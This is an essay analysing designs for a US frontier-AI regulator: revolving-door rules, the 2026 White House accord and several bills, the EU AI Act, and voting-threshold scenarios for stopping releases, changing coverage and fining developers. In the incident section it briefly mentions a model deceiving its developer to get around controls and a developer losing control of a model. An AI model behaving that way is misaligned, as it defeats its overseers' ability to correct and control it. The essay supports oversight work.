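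Evidence about the revolving door is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC trial lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. The results for lawyers based in Washington were less reassuring.

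Model evaluators seem closer to patent examiners than to trial lawyers, who build their reputations by winning in public. Evaluators make technical judgments, mostly out of public view, about a few companies that are also their most likely future employers.

Fewer studies have looked at what revolving-door restrictions achieve. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Marc Law and Cheryl Long, 2011) compared utility regulators in states with and without such laws. Commissioners in states with the laws were less likely to take private-sector jobs afterward, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. States that pass these laws may differ in other ways, so the laws may not explain all of these differences. Still, a loss of expertise would be especially damaging to AI oversight.

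A complete ban on industry backgrounds would also give politicians a convenient reason to exclude people. The administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn.

A narrower rule would bar evaluators, for a year after leaving the SRO, from joining any company whose model they had tested, and the SRO would keep paying them during that year. Board members could face a longer wait, since they would influence the rules for every company. Congress would have to write these limits into the statute, because the federal restrictions on former officials do not automatically cover employees of a private body.

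## Testing designs for an AI regulator on three decisions

As of December 2026, the United States has no agency whose job is to license frontier models or stop their release. It has a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, and Congress has several bills but hasn't agreed on any of them. Most of the bills would let one official decide. That avoids tied votes but gives up whatever protection a second or third vote provides.

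### The accord and the bills

On September 29, President Trump announced the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House announced no way to enforce these promises.

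The companies added dates in December. By the end of the month, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that misses a date can keep releasing models.

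Under Executive Order 14409, the government can also review models before release, but only if developers volunteer them. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes a letter in which he and four other Senate Democrats asked what standards the administration was using.

A bill that Sen. Mark Warner introduced in July would go further. Developers of the most capable models would have to give the government the model weights and the software needed to run them, and the National Security Agency would have 21 days to test each model. But the bill does not require developers to wait for the tests to finish before releasing a model, or specify what happens if testing takes longer, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. A new AI Risk Board in the National Institute of Standards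 and Technology would develop the tests. Under the text from Warner's office (2026), security agencies and the Treasury would choose some of the board's members, and other seats would go to outside experts, including some affiliated with AI developers. The board would adopt its own bylaws within 120 days, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. If those bylaws set the voting threshold, members with industry ties would help choose it.

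In late September, Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected.

Cruz was working on a different bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, but developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the senators had not published the text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Thune said that guardrails for frontier models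 made sense, but Trump disagreed, according to Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

In July, Republican Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. This official would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the private organizations that verify developers' safety work, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

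Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the strictest bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reported that the pause would end only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A board would advise the department, and developers would need the department's final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

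The Digital Platform Commission Act, first introduced in 2022, is the main proposal for a traditional commission. It targeted online platforms and never advanced. Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025) describes a meeting of experts who debated whether to have a commission. They thought that commissions generally follow procedures closely, especially when minority members are present, but that an executive agency might act faster.

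| Proposal | Who decides | Votes needed | Who can dismiss them | If nobody decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September accord | Each company, with an auditor it hires | None | The company | Releases continue |
| Warner's July bill | NSA tests models; a risk board develops the tests | Left to the board's bylaws, it seems | Probably the officials who chose them | Release can go ahead |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | A government office, not yet defined | Probably one official | The president | Release can go ahead |
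| Sanders and Casar's bill | A cabinet department | One official | The president | Models stay off the market |
| FRONTIER Act | An under secretary | One official | The Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss | No new rules or licensed verifiers |
| Digital Platform Commission Act | Five commissioners | Normally a majority | The president, since *Trump v. Slaughter* | Existing rules stay |

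The designs differ more in their default outcomes than in their voting rules. If a president left the new office empty, federal control over releases would end under the Senate draft, but the pause would continue under Sanders and Casar's bill.

### How the European Union divides the work

The European Union's AI Act gives the tasks of warning, advising and deciding to different bodies. A scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. A board with one representative from each member state gives advice and coordinates national authorities. Only the European Commission, the Union's executive, can act against the developer of such a model. It acts through its AI Office, which attends the board's meetings but has no vote.

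Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's changes to the computation threshold take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which either can extend by three more.

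The panel can raise an alarm without the agreement of companies or governments, which makes a danger harder to hide. But the Commission doesn't have to act on it, and developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so a model stays on the market if the Commission does nothing. The Commission decides by a majority of its 27 members, one from each country. Its president can require a member to resign, and Parliament can dismiss all the members with a two-thirds vote. No national leader can dismiss them, which makes the arrangement hard to copy in the United States.

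### Five designs and three conditions

The American bills say little about voting, but Congress could choose among several designs:

- **Four of six:** No more than three members come from one party, and every decision needs four votes, as at the Federal Election Commission (FEC).
- **Three of five:** No more than three members come from one party, and every decision needs three votes, even when seats are empty.
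- **Four of five, or three after a delay:** Four votes take effect at once, and three votes take effect after 90 days. Vollmer suggested about a year for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so 90 days is generous to this design.
- **Industry board:** Eight independent and five industry governors need seven votes for any decision.
- **Single director:** One official decides, and an acting director takes over if the post is empty.

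Suppose each body must decide whether to stop a dangerous release, whether to change which models the law covers, and whether to fine a developer for hiding an incident. It faces each decision once with every seat filled, once with two seats vacant, and once with two members who always vote in the industry's interest.

On the industry board, the five industry governors oppose all three measures, and any vacant or industry-leaning seats are among the independent governors' seats. An agency with a single director can't have two vacancies, so an acting director decides in that condition. In the last condition, the director favors the industry.

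The votes in the following tables are inferred from these assumptions. Only the cases from real agencies are observed evidence. Another assumption is that each proposal reaches a vote, which a hostile chair could prevent at most commissions.

### Stopping a release within thirty days

Suppose a developer may release a model thirty days after submitting it, unless the regulator orders a stop. The timetable could be:

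1. The developer submits the model on day 0.
2. Staff finish testing by day 21, the period in Warner's bill, and find that the model substantially helps with making a biological weapon.
3. The developer responds by day 25.
4. The members vote by day 30.

Every member who does not favor the industry finds the evidence convincing.

| Design | All seats filled | Two seats vacant | Two members favor the industry |
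| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four of six | 6–0, stopped | 4–0, stopped | 4–2, stopped |
| Three of five | 5–0, stopped | 3–0, stopped | 3–2, stopped |
| Four of five, or three after 90 days | 5–0, stopped | 3–0, too late | 3–2, too late |
| Industry board | 8–5, stopped | 6–5, released | 6–7, released |
| Single director | Stopped | Stopped by acting director | Released |

The four-of-six and three-of-five commissions stop the model every time, but in the last two columns they need every remaining member's vote. If one of those members doubts the evidence, the model is released. If each independently has a 90% chance of finding the evidence convincing, the order passes about 66% of the time when it needs four votes and 73% when it needs three.

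The design with a delay fails whenever it has only three votes, because the developer can release the model on day 30. Congress could make the developer wait the full 90 days, but three members could then keep any model off the market for that long, which would make the fourth vote much less important.

The independent governors have an 8–5 majority on the industry board, but they would be outvoted if two of them switched sides. A stop order might also have to wait for the board's government supervisor to review it.

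The default outcome changes these results. Under an approval law like Sanders and Casar's, the dangerous model would be released in only two of the ten cases in the last two columns, compared with five in the table. Those two are the industry board with two industry-leaning independents, which would have the seven votes to approve it, and the director who favors the industry. But the law could also hold up safe models. With two vacancies, the four-of-six commission would need all four remaining members to approve one, and the commission with a delay could approve nothing for 90 days.

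There is little real-world evidence on decisions this fast. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that a department could act quickly without a commission vote, but it did not show that the decision was right.

### Changing which models the law covers

Now suppose the regulator wants to lower its coverage threshold from 10^26 training operations to 10^25, the figure in Sanders and Casar's bill. The staff publish a proposal, take comments and revise it before the members vote, and the process has no deadline.

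On the commissions, members vote by party, and the party that favors the change holds three seats. Any vacant or industry-leaning seats are split evenly between the parties. The independent governors and the single director support the change unless they favor the industry.

| Design | All seats filled | Two seats vacant | Two members favor the industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four of six | 3–3, fails | 2–2, fails | 2–4, fails |
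| Three of five | 3–2, passes | 2–1, fails | 2–3, fails |
| Four of five, or three after 90 days | 3–2, passes after 90 days | 2–1, fails | 2–3, fails |
| Industry board | 8–5, passes | 6–5, fails | 6–7, fails |
| Single director | Passes | Acting director passes it | Fails |

A new threshold can usually wait three months, so the delay does little harm here. It may not help much, though, if the majority expects to keep its seats.

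The results with vacancies depend on how the law counts votes. If a majority of those present were enough, the 2–1 and 6–5 votes would pass. But two commissioners could then decide which companies the whole law applied to.

The closest observed evidence is the FEC's tied votes on how far campaign law reaches and the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) reversals on net neutrality. Under a three-vote rule, an AI regulator could likewise cover developers, exempt them and cover them again while they work on a single series of models.

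A threshold that fell on a fixed schedule would avoid some of these failures, because opponents would need enough votes to stop it from falling. They would not have enough in any of the tied or short-handed votes in the table. But when two members favor the industry, opponents have four votes out of six, three out of five or seven out of thirteen. That is enough to stop the fall under every design, though the commission with a delay would need 90 days. In this example, changing the default therefore prevents gridlock but not capture.

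The example may be too pessimistic about the industry board, because governors from developers already covered might vote with the independents to burden smaller rivals.

### Fining a developer for an unreported incident

Suppose a developer loses control of a model during a test and does not tell the regulator. Gadinis notes that California already requires the largest developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. The FRONTIER Act defines critical safety incidents to include loss of control, theft of model weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

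The staff learn of the incident from an employee, investigate, hear the developer's reply and propose a fine. One member who doesn't favor the industry thinks the incident was too minor to report. The single director agrees with the staff unless the director favors the industry.

| Design | All seats filled | Two seats vacant | Two members favor the industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four of six | 5–1, fined | 3–1, no fine | 3–3, no fine |
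| Three of five | 4–1, fined | 2–1, no fine | 2–3, no fine |
| Four of five, or three after 90 days | 4–1, fined | 2–1, no fine | 2–3, no fine |
| Industry board | 7–6, fined | 5–6, no fine | 5–8, no fine |
| Single director | Fined | Fined by acting director | No fine |

In every multimember body with two members missing or hostile, one other member's honest doubt is enough to prevent a fine. Failing to impose a fine is less serious than failing to stop a dangerous model, because the regulator can wait for new members and try again, as long as the law gives it enough time to bring the case.

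The table also assumes that the staff can investigate without the members' permission. If the staff needed four votes to begin, as at the FEC, the doubtful member could help end the case before anyone knew what had happened. The FEC's low approval rate for investigations its general counsel recommended is evidence of this risk, though some of the refusals may have been sound.

Preset fines like the FEC's are a possible solution. An AI regulator's staff could impose a fixed fine for each day an incident went unreported, and the fine would stand unless the members voted to cancel it. If canceling took the same number of votes as any other decision, the four-of-six commission would do best. Even with two industry-leaning members, only three would vote to cancel, so the fine would stand. On the three-of-five commission, the same three votes would cancel it.

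Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a House draft that would set a civil penalty of $1 million for each violation. That is probably too little to influence a company spending billions of dollars on AI, especially if reporting the incident would delay a release. The EU's limit of 3% of revenue is a stronger deterrent, but it would also let an official punish a political opponent more severely. A large fine therefore needs more protection against misuse than a routine one.

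### Different thresholds for different decisions

No single threshold suits all three decisions. A stop order may be useless if it takes thirty days to issue, while a large fine can wait. Buchanan and Tullock's case for using several thresholds applies here, but each threshold should account for the harm from doing nothing as well as the harm from a bad decision.

A five-member commission could use these rules:

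| Decision | Votes needed | If the votes are missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause a release for 21 days | 2 | The developer may release the model |
| Stop a release for longer | 3 | The pause lapses |
| Halt a scheduled fall in the coverage threshold | 4 | The threshold falls |
| Cancel a preset fine | 4 | The fine stands |
| Impose a larger fine | 4 | Only the preset fine applies |

The short pause would help most when members disagree about the evidence. Suppose two of the five members favor the industry and one of the other three has doubts. An ordinary stop order would fail 2–3, but the two convinced members could still order a pause. The staff would then have 21 days to repeat the test, and the doubtful member could ask for any missing evidence. If the doubtful member were then convinced, three votes would confirm the stop. Otherwise the developer could release the model on day 51 instead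 of day 30.

A pause would also work with only three members in office, even if one disagreed. Confirming it, however, would take all three votes, because the rule counts vacant seats. Congress could instead accept a majority of the members in office, but that would let two people keep a model off the market permanently. A reasonable compromise might be to let two of three members extend the pause once and require three votes for anything longer.

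Requiring four of the five commissioners' votes to halt the scheduled fall in the coverage threshold would fix the weakness in the earlier example, because the three opponents could no longer stop it. But two members could then keep the threshold falling until it covered companies that posed little danger, which makes a minimum threshold more important.

The SEC has used similar emergency powers for decades. It can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days without a prior hearing. Its rules also let one commissioner, serving as "duty officer", make urgent decisions that the full commission can review. This shows that a commission can combine fast temporary action by a few members with slower decisions by a majority. The SEC's experience is weaker evidence about AI regulation, because it is usually easier to judge whether a company has published misleading information than whether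 a model is dangerous.

Congress could also let a pause continue unless a majority canceled it. That would protect the public better when seats were vacant, but two members could block a release indefinitely if the others were absent or divided. A pause that lapses is harder to misuse because its supporters have to keep persuading their colleagues to renew it.

### Using a pause against a rival

Two members who favored an established developer could pause a competitor's model. Even a 21-day delay might help the established company if it was about to release its own model. The two members would not need to prove anything, because the pause would delay the competitor before the full commission voted. Since presidents can dismiss commissioners, the White House could also press two members to pause a model from a company it disliked.

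Suppose a regulator can pause releases, and one pause in ten stops a dangerous model while the other nine delay safe ones. The power is worth having only if the harm prevented by that one pause exceeds the total harm caused by the other nine. That seems likely for a model that could help cause a pandemic, but not for one that might give bad financial advice. The statute should therefore limit pauses to a short list of severe dangers.

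Congress could also require a written test result from the staff before any pause and allow only one pause per model unless new evidence appeared. It could limit each member to joining, say, two unconfirmed pauses a year, so that someone who used one against a rival would have fewer left for a real emergency. Requiring the two members to come from different parties would make partisan misuse harder, but it would also make a pause impossible on a commission whose members all came from one party, which is now a realistic prospect at the FCC.

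These limits would not stop two members who believed a weak test result because it came from a company they trusted. A quick second test by people outside the regulator would help more, but the pause allows time for one only if those testers already have security clearances and access to the model.

### Relabeling decisions to get the easier vote

When different decisions need different numbers of votes, commissioners have a reason to argue about what kind of decision they are making. Two commissioners who could not find a third vote for a stop order might order one pause after another. Three commissioners who wanted to exempt a company from the law might call the exemption a technical correction.

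In the 1970s the SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin's shares for more than a year by issuing a new ten-day order whenever the last one expired. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the commission could not renew a suspension on the same facts.

European governments had a similar dispute over working hours. In 1993 they adopted limits as a health and safety measure, which needed only a qualified majority. Britain argued that the limits were social policy, which needed unanimity, so any one government could have vetoed them. The dispute lasted until 1996, when the European Court of Justice upheld nearly all of the law, striking down only a provision that treated Sunday as the normal day of rest.

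Letting the members settle disputes over which voting rule applies would not work well. If a simple majority decided, three members could avoid every four-vote requirement by relabeling the decision. The US Senate showed this danger in 2013, when a simple majority changed its rules on nominees by reinterpreting them. If any two members could instead demand the higher threshold, they could repeatedly require four votes for routine business.

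The statute could instead define each decision by its effect. Any orders that kept the same model off the market for more than 21 days in total would need three votes, whatever the commissioners called them. Any change that added or removed a developer would count as a change in coverage. Staff could apply these definitions by counting days and companies, and courts could check the results quickly. New evidence that justified a second pause would be harder to define this way, so members who wanted to prolong a pause would probably argue mostly about what counts as such evidence.
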